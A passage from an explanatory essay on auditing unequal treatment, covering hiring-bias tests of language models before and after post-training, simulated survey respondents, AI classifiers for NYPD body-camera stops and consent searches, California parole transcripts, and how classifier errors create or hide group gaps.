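| **Female** | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 times |
| **Disabled** | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 times |
| **One year of education** | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 times |
| **One year of work experience** | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 times |
| **Higher average skill (one standard deviation)** | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 times |
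| **Higher grades (one standard deviation)** | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 times |

The weights on race and sex grew only a little faster than those on qualifications. Being Black helped a candidate about as much as 10 extra months of education before post-training and 12 months after. Measured the same way, the disability penalty fell from about 19 months to 11. Wang and colleagues describe it as getting worse, which is true of the odds. These conversions are rough because the early weights are small. They suggest that post-training mostly made the models better at choosing between candidates, which also made an existing preference for Black candidates and women easier to see.

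On this reading, the pre-trained models were less neutral than they appeared, but the mirror argument still fails because their underlying preference on race was the reverse of the employers'.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) provide a further check by signalling race with names instead of stating it. They tested ten models before and after post-training, running 121,600 choices on each version. Before post-training, five models significantly favoured Black names, three favoured white names and two showed no clear preference. Afterwards, none significantly favoured white names. Post-training shifted the models towards Black names by 1.5 points on average, but Gemma 3 and Granite 4 accounted for nearly all of this shift.

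Before post-training, these two models favoured white names by 7.1 and 6.5 points. This is the strongest evidence of pro-white bias in the pre-trained models, but it is weak support for Gao and colleagues because both models largely ignored whether the applicant's skills matched the job. Their regression weights on matching skills were 0.30 and 0.03, compared with 1.3 to 2.2 for five other pre-trained models. Those five were at least partly doing the task, and their preferences ranged from 1 point in favour of white names to 4 points in favour of Black names.

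Discrimination in hiring may leave little trace in the text that models learn from. An employer who ignores an application usually writes nothing, and anything he does write stays in the company's files. The web does, however, contain a lot of writing about research on discrimination. Gao and colleagues and Bone and colleagues tested names taken from published experiments, including Lakisha and Jamal, so a model could have learned to associate these names with people whom employers wrongly reject. Repeating the tests with equally distinctive names that no famous study has used would show whether this affects the results.

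### Tracing what post-training adds

Even when a model is biased in the same direction as people, the bias may not have come from their everyday writing. Employers discriminate against older applicants, and so did most of the models that Bone and colleagues tested. But post-training made the models 3.6 points less likely to choose an applicant over 40, and eight of the ten models shifted that way.

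The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo 3 models at several stages of training, so Bone and colleagues could look for the stage that produced the penalty for age. The penalty was 5 points in the pre-trained model and 10 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of good answers. It hardly changed after that. A researcher with access only to the finished model would probably have attributed the whole penalty to attitudes in the pre-training text.

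The fine-tuning examples don't always explain the result in an obvious way. For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak had a smaller Olmo 3 model write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the worker's sex. After fine-tuning, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times those for the pre-trained model, and two further stages of post-training raised this to 2.8 and then 3.1 times. Yet the fine-tuning examples contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared in them mainly with men.

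Part of the first jump could come from the prompts, because the pre-trained model completed a first-person description while the others followed an instruction. That difference doesn't affect the later increases. Post-training made women more common across occupations but kept the pre-trained model's stereotypes about which jobs are more male or female. A model's ranking of jobs from most male to most female may therefore reflect its pre-training text more closely than the share of women it assigns to any one job.

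Wang and colleagues did find a plausible cause in the training examples for the models' less favourable treatment of disabled candidates. Among 110,295 safety-related conversations used to fine-tune Olmo 3, those arguing for equal treatment were 34% less common for disability than for sex, and 40% less common than for race. This is only a correlation in one family of models. Retraining a model with more of these conversations about disability would be a proper test.

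### What the test itself adds

A model's apparent preference also depends on the task. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini was 1.85 points more likely to advance women than men. When Keita and colleagues asked the same model to estimate salaries, it gave the male versions of resumes $899 more on average, although some of that gap came from descriptive phrases the researchers had added. These results don't contradict each other, since human employers could also interview more women and pay them less. But a researcher who ran only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which sex the model favours in general.

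Small changes to an experiment can also have large effects. GPT-oss-120b answered yes to 13% of applications when Gao and colleagues tested for racial bias and to 45% when they tested for sex bias with the same instructions. They don't explain the difference. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Gaps of up to 12 points then appeared, favouring Black and female candidates.

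### Simulated respondents and machine bias

*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), by Julien Boelaert and colleagues, gives reasons why an auditor who can't survey a police department shouldn't have a model answer as 500 of its officers instead. Boelaert and colleagues found that on any one topic, a model's answers are far from people's and vary too little, and that the direction of the error can change from one topic to the next. They call this pattern machine bias. Critics of simulated respondents had mostly worried about a consistent social bias, such as answers that always resemble those of wealthy liberals.

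This invented example shows what that would do to a comparison between police officers and residents:

| Share who agree | Real officers / residents | Simulated officers / residents |
|---|---|---|
| **The courts are fair** | 70% / 50% | 41% / 39% |
| **Sentences should be longer** | 55% / 35% | 70% / 68% |

The real groups differ by 20 points on both questions, and the simulated ones by only 2. The simulated answers are also about 20 points too low on the first question and 24 too high on the second. Because the error changes with the topic, the auditor can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. Correcting it would take real answers to each question, and the auditor would then have no use for the simulated ones.

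Chuyao Wang used two small language models, from Alibaba and Meta, to simulate answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey, based on the profiles of 685 real people from each of 30 countries. When the better model was given only a person's age and sex, the typical correlation between real and simulated country averages was −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52, but further details about the person did not consistently help. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries did slightly better, at 0.55, and came much closer to the actual values.

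The simulations almost completely failed to predict individuals' answers. Within a country, the typical correlation between a real person's answers and the simulated ones was no higher than 0.03, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary regression on five demographic facts. When Chuyao Wang ran the same simulation twice, 95% of the variation among simulated people from one country was random. The simulations gave some indication of what Finns think on average, but almost none of how one Finn differs from another.

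The format of the questions could even reverse a result. The model ranked countries almost backwards on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with a correlation of −0.82. On that question, a lower number meant stronger agreement, but the prompt gave only the range of numbers. Labeling the ends of such scales in words corrected most of the reversals. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, had already urged caution about such answers. Chuyao Wang reports that they found the order and labels of the options strongly affected the answers, which were nearly evenly spread once they adjusted for those effects.

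Larger models with more information can do better. Chuyao Wang describes a 2024 study in which researchers gave models interviews with real people or their earlier survey answers. The models matched those people's answers 82% to 86% as consistently as the people matched their own two weeks later. But to use this method on a police department, the auditor would first have to interview its officers, and if an officer hid a prejudice in the interview, the simulation of that officer probably wouldn't show it either.

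### Looking inside the model

Post-training might change a model's answers without removing the associations it learned from human text. Researchers have tried to detect these associations indirectly. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs and more often chose to convict them and sentence them to death. Yet the models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly.

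The study is good evidence that a language model can give polite answers while making harsh judgements. We can learn little from it about what people think today, because the stereotypes behind the models' judgements were more negative than anything people now willingly express. We can't tell from the models' answers whether people are hiding their views, the training text preserves the prejudices of earlier generations, or the models exaggerate.

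Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked at a model's internal calculations instead of its answers. As a model processes text, it represents what it has read so far as long lists of numbers, called representations. Fuentes and Mueller collected these lists for sentences by supposed experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for sentences by beginners. They then calculated an expertise direction and a score:

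e = (average list for experts) − (average list for beginners)

score = (h · e) / (length of e)

Here h is the list of numbers for a new text, and a higher score should mean that the model represents the person as more expert. To check that the direction e affects decisions, the researchers added it to the model's numbers while the model judged applicants for an IT job. With the smallest of their three models, this raised the share of applicants hired from 50% to 75%, and subtracting e lowered it to 25%.

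The scores differed between applicants of different races and sexes, but the hiring rates did not differ significantly. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of a model's behaviour underestimate its bias. This is a sensible warning for anyone about to deploy the model, because a small change in the prompt or further training might cause the hidden difference in scores to affect its decisions.

The hidden difference is not necessarily the human one. In a second experiment, Fuentes and Mueller gave the models career questions written by GPT-5 and added a line stating an imaginary user's race, sex, income or other background. The smallest model gave white and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while a larger model from the same family gave high scores to Hispanic, Black and low-income users. No single human prejudice fits both patterns. According to a note to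 the main chart, the experiment also found no significant differences by race or sex, which seems to conflict with the paper's summary. In the third model, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, even though adding e led it to hire more people, so it is unclear whether the score measures perceived expertise in that model.

Post-training also changes a model's internal representations. Wang and colleagues changed one demographic label at a time on resumes and measured how far each change shifted the larger Olmo 3 model's representations towards choosing that candidate. In the last layer, post-training had increased the shift in favour of women and Black candidates and added a shift against disabled candidates. Examining a post-trained model's representations therefore doesn't show what it learned from the pre-training text unaltered.

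### What the outputs are evidence of

A hiring test of a language model gives direct evidence about the model. If an employer uses the model to screen applicants, a gap between otherwise identical applications is unequal treatment by that employer's system, wherever the model learned it. The test should use the same model version, instructions and kind of resume as the employer does, because each can change the result. Testing a model before and after post-training can also give evidence about the developer's choices.

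Evidence about people is much harder to get this way. A model's answers can suggest a hypothesis that a researcher can then test on employers, for example that they penalise disability more in some occupations than in others. Finding the same bias in several models supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because the models are not independent. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made different companies' models much more alike in the applicants they chose, and somewhat more alike in their biases.

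Agreement between a model and an institution's staff can mislead an auditor too. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased hiring system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. If recruiters already use a model, their decisions may resemble its answers because the recruiters followed its advice.

To learn about one institution from a model's outputs, an auditor would have to compare two models that differ only in the institution's text. The auditor could take two copies of the same pre-trained model, train one on reports from one police department and the other on an equal amount from another, and give both the same test. Any bias the copies share would largely cancel out. The auditor should then repeat the comparison with the two departments' reports mixed at random, to see how large a difference arises by chance. As with word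 embeddings, a clear result would show only how the two departments write about people, not how they treat them.

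## Can AI find unequal treatment in an institution's own records?

Police body-camera footage is much better evidence of police conduct than a general-purpose language model's answers. It shows particular officers dealing with particular people, and an auditor can often link it to reports of what happened next. If an AI system flags a recording as suspicious, someone can watch it and check. The system's training can still distort the results, but the auditor can estimate how often by comparing its output with human judgements of the same recordings.

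The most detailed example is a court-approved study of the New York police. It found that AI can help locate stops that officers failed to report, and can measure how officers ask to search people. Its evidence that officers treat people differently by race is harder to interpret.

### Respect at traffic stops in Oakland

The method goes back to a 2017 study of traffic stops in Oakland, California, by Rob Voigt and colleagues. People rated a sample of officers' remarks for respect without knowing the driver's race. A model learned which wording went with high ratings, such as apologies and formal titles, and then scored the officers' other remarks. According to *AI for Research*, the team's summary of its methods, the study covered nearly 1,000 stops and found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black people, after controlling for the circumstances.

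In later work, members of the team found that an officer's first 45 words, spoken in about 27 seconds, help predict whether a stop will end in a search, handcuffing or an arrest. They also compared footage from before and after a training course and found that officers gave the reason for the stop more often after the course.

The Oakland study measured how respectful the officers' words sounded to ordinary readers. The New York study required answering the legal question of whether a person was free to walk away.

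### Unreported stops in New York

In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal court found that New York police had been stopping people without reasonable suspicion and engaging in racial profiling. The court appointed an independent monitor and ordered the police to introduce body cameras. In 2021, it approved two studies of the footage.

New York law divides police encounters into four levels. At Level 1 an officer asks for information, and at Level 2 the officer may ask accusatory questions, but the person can still leave. Level 3 is a stop, which requires reasonable suspicion of a crime, and Level 4 is an arrest or summons. Officers must fill in a form for everyone they stop. Earlier research, including work on data from 2008 to 2011, relied on these forms, so it missed stops that officers hadn't reported.

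In one of the two studies, *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices*, Doherty and Chen (2025) had retired New York judges watch recordings from two months of 2022. The judges found an unreported stop in 19 of 622 encounters (3%) that officers had recorded as low-level (Level 1 or 2). Officers recorded about 200,000 low-level encounters in those two months, of which about 62% would have been suitable for review. This implies roughly 3,800 encounters with an unreported stop, with a margin of error from about 2,200 to 5,600. By the same arithmetic, officers had recorded only about 2,100 suitable encounters as stops.

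Reviewers cannot watch all this footage. New York officers recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023, and the monitor's team audits about 575 encounters every three months. In the other study, *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026) tried to train classifiers to direct reviewers to the right recordings. The monitor, Mylan Denerstein, filed the researchers' report with the court in April 2026.

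### From a recording to a probability

The team first transcribed the recordings with the speech recognition service of Axon, whose platform holds the department's footage. They then matched the transcripts to decisions that human experts had already made. The retired judges had reviewed 1,702 of the encounters, and members of the monitor's team had reviewed another 1,156, all of which officers had recorded as Level 2. The team used a third sample, of 1,770 stops in which officers had reported asking for consent to a search, for a separate study of wording.

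The classifier that worked best overall, a support vector machine, gives each transcript a score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each x measures how prominent a word or short phrase is in the transcript, and each w is a weight learned from the labelled examples. The classifier uses the 5,000 most common words and phrases of up to three words. Phrases such as "we stopped you" and "put your hands" make the classifier more likely to label the transcript as a stop.

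A score has no natural meaning, so the team converted it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β))

They chose α and β to make the probabilities match the results. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 encounters with a probability near 0.6 will be stops. The classifiers came fairly close to this, though they tended to be slightly overconfident.

The team trained each classifier on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing. They used equal numbers of each kind of encounter, so guessing would be right half the time.

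| Task | Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate correctly documented stops from low-level encounters** | Officers, confirmed by judges | 91.0% |
| **Find unreported stops among Level 2 recordings** | Monitor's team | 72.9% |
| **Separate all stops from low-level encounters** | Judges and monitor's team | 81.7% |
| **Separate unlawful stops from lawful ones** | Judges | 71.6% |

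The 91.0% is the least useful figure for an auditor, because its test left out every encounter that officers had documented wrongly. The test that produced the 72.9% is closer to an auditor's real problem. The team also tried two small pre-trained language models, which did no better than the weighted words. That helps auditors, because anyone can read a list of weights.

### A shorter list for reviewers

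The monitor's team had found unreported stops in 216 of its 1,156 recordings, or 18.7%. Voigt and colleagues calculated that if reviewers had started with the recordings the classifier ranked highest, they would have found half of all the unreported stops while watching about a quarter of the footage. Of the top 300 recordings, 36.3% contained unreported stops.

The other half ranked lower, so a low score does not clear an officer. Some of these stops may have depended on things a transcript leaves out, such as several officers standing around someone.

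The hit rate would also fall in footage where unreported stops are rarer. The top 300 contained 50% of the unreported stops and 20% of the genuine low-level encounters. Suppose that 3% of recordings contain an unreported stop, as in the judges' sample, and that the classifier separates them equally well. The hit rate among recordings ranked this highly would then be

(0.03 × 0.50) / (0.03 × 0.50 + 0.97 × 0.20) = 7%

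This is still more than double the rate from random selection, but 13 of every 14 flagged recordings would be false alarms.

Voigt and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that the top 3% of the 183,000 low-level recordings made each month in 2025, or 5,490 recordings, might nearly all show unreported stops. The 3% appears to be a mistake. The classifier made 7 correct picks at the top of its ranking before its first error. Those 7 were 3% of the 216 unreported stops, but only 0.6% of the recordings. Applying 0.6% to the monthly total would give about 1,100 recordings, and even that assumes unreported stops are as common in all low-level footage as in the Level 2 sample.

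A figure from the monitor also makes the larger number implausible. Lau (2026), in *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor*, puts the unreported stops in 2025 at almost 10,000. At 5,490 recordings a month, the classifier would flag about 66,000 a year. Cameras often record the same encounter about three times, but that would still leave around 20,000 encounters, about twice the monitor's figure.

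The classifier is designed to pick the worst cases, so reviewers can't use its picks to estimate how common unreported stops are. Voigt and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the monitor's random samples to track progress and using the classifier to find individual cases.

### What "language more like a stop" means

In low-level encounters, the classifiers also gave Black and Hispanic civilians stop probabilities 5 to 11 percentage points higher than those for white civilians and civilians of other races. In the monitor's sample, the gap was 11.2 points for Black civilians and 7.8 for Hispanic civilians. After the team controlled for sex, borough and local crime, the gaps were 8.9 and 5.5 points.

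These probabilities depend on how common stops were in the training data, and about half the encounters in the combined sample were stops. Among ordinary low-level encounters, the same language would indicate a much lower chance of a stop. The figures therefore don't mean that officers detained an extra 5 to 11 of every 100 Black and Hispanic civilians.

The experts also considered the encounters in this comparison low-level rather than stops, so when the classifier gives one a high probability of being a stop, it is wrong by their standard. There are three plausible reasons why it makes this mistake more often for Black and Hispanic civilians. Officers may be more commanding or suspicious towards them without quite detaining them, which is how Voigt and colleagues read the result. The experts may have missed some real stops. Or the classifier may be reacting to language that has nothing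 to do with detention.

The third possibility is serious because the classifier's input includes the civilian's words as well as everyone else's. In the combined data, 57% of encounters with Black civilians were stops, compared with 30% for white civilians and those of other races. A classifier could learn that expressions more common among Black New Yorkers predict a stop. The phrases it associated with unreported stops included "ain't got nothing", which Voigt and colleagues think civilians probably said.

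The researchers tested whether dialect explained the gap by training a classifier only on encounters with Black civilians, so that it could not use differences between racial groups to recognise a stop. It still gave Black civilians in low-level encounters probabilities 6.8 points higher, and Hispanic civilians 6.9 points higher. This makes it less likely that dialect explains the whole gap, but doesn't rule that out. If police more often stop young men or people from certain neighbourhoods, the classifier could have learned how those groups speak.

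The white civilians may also have had different kinds of encounters. Level 1 includes talking to crime victims and possible witnesses. If more of the white civilians were victims or witnesses, their encounters would sound less like stops even if officers treated everyone alike. This objection is weaker for the monitor's sample, which contains only Level 2 encounters.

In the judges' sample, the team counted an encounter as Black if anyone the officers dealt with was Black. Larger groups are more likely to include a Black person, and officers probably also give them more commands, so group size may explain some of the gap. The monitor's sample used the race of the main person instead, and the gap appeared there too.

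The gap is therefore a reason to look more closely at how officers speak in low-level encounters. It doesn't measure unequal treatment, and Voigt and colleagues say it does not establish discriminatory intent. A direct follow-up would give reviewers only the officers' words, with any clues to the civilian's race removed, and ask whether the civilian would have felt free to leave.

### Were the stops of Black people more often unlawful?

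Voigt and colleagues used their last classifier to estimate how likely each stop was to be unlawful. Among reported stops, the racial gaps were small and not significant after controls. Among unreported stops, the estimates were 22 points higher for Black civilians and 17 points higher for Hispanic civilians. When they trained the classifier only on stops of Black civilians, these gaps fell to about 15 and 12.5 points. This suggests that racial differences in language had inflated the first estimates, although training on fewer stops could also make the scores less extreme.

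The judges' own decisions neither confirm nor contradict this. Doherty and Chen estimated that, in otherwise similar circumstances, officers lacked reasonable suspicion in 6% of stops of Black people, 4% of stops of Hispanic people and 1% of stops of everyone else. The difference was statistically significant only for Black people, and only when they excluded eight people whose race was unknown. Nearly 90% of the people stopped were Black or Hispanic. After adjustment for circumstances, the comparison group provided only as much information as a sample of 50 people would, so the study could not reliably detect anything smaller than a doubling of the risk.

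Classifying more footage would add white civilians to the sample, but their stops would have estimated labels instead of judges' decisions. It would be better to use the classifier to find more stops of white people for the judges to review, with some chosen at random so that the sample doesn't contain only obvious cases.

Even without a classifier, the judges' results show that Black people made up a larger share of the type of stop that was more often unlawful. The judges found that 46% of the stops officers made on their own initiative were unlawful, compared with 11% of those that followed a call or a complaint. Black people made up 68% of those stopped on an officer's own initiative and 58% of those stopped for other reasons.

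### What the labels inherit

A classifier trained on experts' decisions learns to predict those decisions, including the mistakes. Of 1,178 reported stops, police supervisors found that 11 lacked reasonable suspicion, while the judges found that 117 did. Only two stops were in both groups. A classifier trained on the supervisors' decisions would have learned that almost every stop was lawful, and an audit based on it would have cleared the department.

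The judges are a better source because they have years of experience with such cases and are not responsible for the officers. But they often disagreed. Two judges reviewed each person's treatment, and a third was needed for 25% of the people in the sample of stops and 8% of those in the low-level sample. For 7% of the stops, no two judges agreed on whether the stop was lawful. Another panel might therefore have agreed with the classifier in some of the cases counted as its errors.

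The judges also saw the civilians and read the police paperwork. If the judges were quicker or slower to see a Black person as detained, the classifier could learn the same bias. A persuasive report could also make a stop look more lawful than the footage alone would. Doherty and Chen recognised that paperwork might sway the judges, and they left 26 people out of the lawfulness analysis because their stop reports turned up only after the judges had decided.

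A classifier that learns from well-documented stops may also rely on the phrase "business card", and it will then tend to miss officers who neither offer a card nor report the stop. Officers have to offer their card after a stop that doesn't end in an arrest or summons, so the phrase was among those the classifiers associated with stops. In the judges' sample of stops, officers offered a card in 64% of the reported stops where the rule applied, but in only 29% of the unreported ones.

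### Who said what?

On average, the software made 31 errors for every 100 words spoken. It was much worse at telling speakers apart, with a diarisation error rate of 71%. This rate is the total time the software missed speech, detected speech that wasn't there or confused the speakers, as a share of the speaking time. Voigt and colleagues call this performance "largely unusable" and based most of their analyses on all the words spoken, regardless of speaker.

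Professional transcribers corrected 341 of the transcripts. The team had hoped for far more, but the transcribers had to work inside the police video platform, and many gave up. The main classifier was right 87.6% of the time on corrected transcripts and 81.2% on the rest. Better transcripts probably explain only part of that difference, because all the corrected ones came from the judges' sample, while the others included the monitor's harder cases.

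Speech recognition can fail on the words an auditor needs, and these errors matter more than random ones. Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, studied police radio in Baltimore, where officers use number codes. The software regularly missed "10" and "4", which are part of common codes. The researchers used a small set of human transcripts to correct the resulting counts statistically.

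It is unclear whether the New York software made more transcription errors for some people than for others. Voigt and colleagues say they expect more errors in officers' speech than in civilians', yet conclude that results about officers are more reliable. That conclusion requires officers' speech to have fewer errors, which is more likely because officers wear the microphone. The researchers give no error rates by the civilian's race. If the software made more errors for Black civilians, the measured racial gaps could be too large or too small, depending on which words it got wrong.

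Video could show some details that the transcripts lack, such as where the officers stood. But Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in one case out of four, AI models failed to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

### How officers ask to search

Police may search someone without other legal grounds if the person freely agrees. Whether the agreement is voluntary depends partly on how the officer asks, so the officer's words are part of the conduct being audited. The study of consent searches therefore required no judgement about how much an encounter sounded like a stop.

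The department's guide tells officers to ask for consent in a way that gets a clear yes or no. It suggests starting with "I can only search you, if you consent. Do you understand?" The team searched the recordings of 1,770 stops from 2023 in which officers had reported asking for consent.

| Wording | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| **"Search"** | 46.0% |
| **"Consent"** | 12.7% |
| **"You understand"** | 20.8% |
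| **All three of these** | 3.2% |
| **A request to "check"** | 36.7% |
| **A request with "mind", as in "do you mind"** | 16.8% |

The first four rows count a word no matter who said it or which recording of the stop it appears in, which gives officers the benefit of the doubt. Speech recognition has the opposite effect because it misses words. The software caught "consent" in four of the six encounters where it appeared in the human transcripts, and "search" in 80 of 93. After allowing generously for such misses, Voigt and colleagues estimate that at least 75% of the stops contained no mention of "consent" and at least 40% no mention of "search". The allowance for "consent" is rough because it is based on only six encounters.

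The word "check" makes a search sound smaller than it is. "Do you mind?" is worse, because both "yes" and "no" can mean a refusal. One person who was asked if he minded the officer taking a look answered, "No, I don't want you to take a look." Another refused by saying he did mind. An officer who hears only the first word could easily mistake a refusal for consent.

In about 48 of the stops (2.7%), someone, almost always a civilian, used a phrase such as "I don't consent". Officers had recorded consent as given in about half of these cases. Some of these people may have changed their minds, so a person needs to review the recordings, but there are few enough for one person to watch them all.

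The racial comparisons are less conclusive than the overall counts. Officers used "mind" requests in 20.6% of stops of Black people and 15.3% of stops of everyone else, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But when the team compared Black, Hispanic and other civilians as three separate groups, it found no significant differences. Only 102 of the stops involved people who were neither Black nor Hispanic.

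Recordings of stops of Black and Hispanic people also contained about 20% more commands. The team counted any remark that began with a verb, such as "stop" or "wait", as a command. Speakers were hard to tell apart, so the count may include civilians telling officers to stop.

The sample also leaves out every consent search that officers did not report, and some officers may have switched on their cameras only after asking for consent. An officer who searches people without consent has good reason to leave both the report and the footage incomplete.

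### California's parole hearings

Parole hearings leave a fuller record. Hong (2023) analysed 35,105 California hearings held between 2007 and 2019 for people serving life sentences. The transcripts come to about five million pages. Hong's dissertation, *Project Recon*, came from the project that Bell and colleagues had described.

Here AI extracted facts instead of estimating how a judge would see an encounter. People first labelled 688 transcripts. Programs then took standard details from the title and closing pages. Hand-written rules and pre-trained language models found other details in the dialogue, such as the candidate's education, any job offer and the date of the last disciplinary report. Hong left out some details with unreliable labels and used the rest in regressions that predicted whether the board granted parole.

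A reader can check an extracted fact against its source page more easily than a probability that a conversation was a stop. Extraction still produces errors, so Hong repeated the main analysis using only the 688 hand-labelled transcripts. Commissioners may rely on evidence missing from the transcripts, so another check excluded hearings that involved confidential information.

Hong found that the choice of commissioner significantly affected a candidate's chances. For each of 52 commissioners, the dissertation compares the share of candidates granted parole with the range that chance alone would produce. Suppose, for example, that the board grants parole in 20% of hearings and a commissioner has heard 400 cases. If commissioners were interchangeable, this commissioner's rate would fall between about 16% and 24% in 95% of such samples:

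20% ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 20% ± 3.9 points

A rate of 35% would be far outside that range. It could still reflect unusually strong candidates, so the audit also needs the extracted facts about each case. As with the Harris County magistrates, inconsistency alone is not evidence of bias.

Hong reports racial disparities in the quality of candidates' legal representation and in their opportunity to speak at the hearing. Both factors helped predict the outcome after controlling for the facts of the case. The dissertation distinguishes between candidates with privately hired lawyers and those without, but hiring a lawyer may also be a sign of money or family support, which could help a candidate in other ways.

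These findings make it harder to decide what an auditor should hold constant. Comparing only candidates with the same kind of lawyer shows whether commissioners treat similarly represented people alike, but it hides any disadvantage that comes from having a worse lawyer. A parole board could therefore pass this test while Black candidates still had a lower chance of release. If the auditor doesn't control for the type of lawyer, the comparison includes that disadvantage, although commissioners may not have caused it.

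## How do errors in machine labels distort an audit, and how can they be corrected?

Classifiers that label police recordings and programs that read parole transcripts make mistakes. If the mistakes are more common for one racial group, they can make the audit show a gap in treatment that doesn't exist. If they are equally common for every group, they make a real gap look smaller. An auditor can correct both problems by having people label a random sample of the same cases, but any bias in those people's labels will carry over into the result.

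### How a false gap arises

Suppose that officers are disrespectful in 10% of encounters with group A and 10% of encounters with group B. A classifier catches 80% of the disrespectful encounters in each group. It also wrongly flags 5% of the respectful encounters in group A and 10% of those in group B, perhaps because it mistakes the way people in group B speak for a sign of conflict. The share of encounters it flags is

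flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

where sensitivity is the share of disrespectful encounters that the classifier catches. In group A, it flags 0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5% of encounters. In group B, it flags 0.8 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 17%. An auditor who trusts it will report a gap of 4.5 percentage points, although officers treated both groups alike. More footage would only make the auditor more confident. With 100,000 encounters per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 4.2 to 4.8 points.

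Unequal errors can also hide discrimination. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of respectful encounters in both groups but caught only half of the disrespectful encounters with group B. If officers were disrespectful in 16.7% of encounters with group B, the classifier would flag 12.5% of all encounters with that group, the same share as for group A.

The effect of equal errors is easier to predict. Let specificity be the share of respectful encounters that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged, so the false alarm rate is 1 − specificity. The formula above then becomes

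flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the last term cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's share from the other's:

measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

If a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in both groups, the measured gap between them is 0.75 times the true gap. For example, if the true rates are 10% and 20%, the classifier flags 12.5% and 20%, so the measured gap is 7.5 percentage points instead of 10.

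A classifier's overall accuracy does not show whether its errors will create or hide a gap between groups. The classifier that created the false gap of 4.5 points is right about 91% of the time. Another classifier might catch 80% of the disrespect and wrongly flag 20% of respectful encounters in both groups. It would be right only 80% of the time but would correctly report no gap. A program that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time and could never find a gap. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a study whose labels were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals from those labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

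### Errors that depend on the person described

Language models make different errors about different people. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) examines 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists labelled 789 of the interviews by hand, marking, for example, whether a parent hoped for a religious life for the child. The researchers gave the same task to ChatGPT and two versions of Meta's Llama 2, with detailed instructions and worked examples.

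*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, 2026) reports that the models' errors varied with the speaker's refugee status, sex and education. A comparison of refugees with their neighbours could therefore have found differences that came from the models. Translation may be one cause, because the Rohingya interviews were put into Bengali before a machine translated them into English. Small classifiers that the team trained on the sociologists' labels were more accurate and less biased. The language models tested dated from 2023, and newer ones probably make fewer errors, but their errors could still be more frequent for some groups than for others.

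Machine labels can have an average error close to zero and still distort an audit, because errors in opposite directions for different groups can cancel out. Wang, Guo and McCarty used language models to fill in missing answers to a hurricane survey in Florida. Their best method had almost no bias overall, but the models systematically gave answers that were too low for the most vulnerable people. An auditor should therefore calculate the errors separately for every group in the comparison.

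### When a model has already seen the answers

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, divide research with language models into prediction problems and estimation problems, which need different safeguards. In a prediction problem, the researcher uses text to forecast something that others have recorded, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. In an estimation problem, the model labels the text and the researcher uses the labels in a further calculation, as in the example about disrespect.

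Using a model for prediction requires avoiding training leakage, which is any overlap between the model's training data and the test cases. Otherwise the model may reproduce an outcome from that data instead of predicting it. Ludwig and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict from short descriptions whether 10,000 bills in Congress had passed. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Because so few bills passed, always answering "no" would have been more accurate, at 92.6% for the House and 94.0% for the Senate.

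To test for leakage, the researchers gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked it to write the rest. It completed 344 of them exactly, so it had almost certainly seen those in training. When told to ignore everything after the bill's date, it still completed 330 exactly. With 10,000 financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact copies from 60 to 73. The test can miss leakage, because a model can benefit from having seen a text without being able to recite it.

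An auditor who wants to predict the outcomes of appeals from published opinions faces the same risk. The safest approach is to use a model whose developer has published its final weights (the numbers it learned in training) and to test it only on cases from after the weights were published. Confidential case notes are also safe if they have never been public.

Estimation requires a validation sample, a random subset of cases that trusted people have labelled. Ludwig and colleagues show that the bias in a regression on machine labels depends on how the errors vary with the traits being studied. For a comparison of two groups, this means

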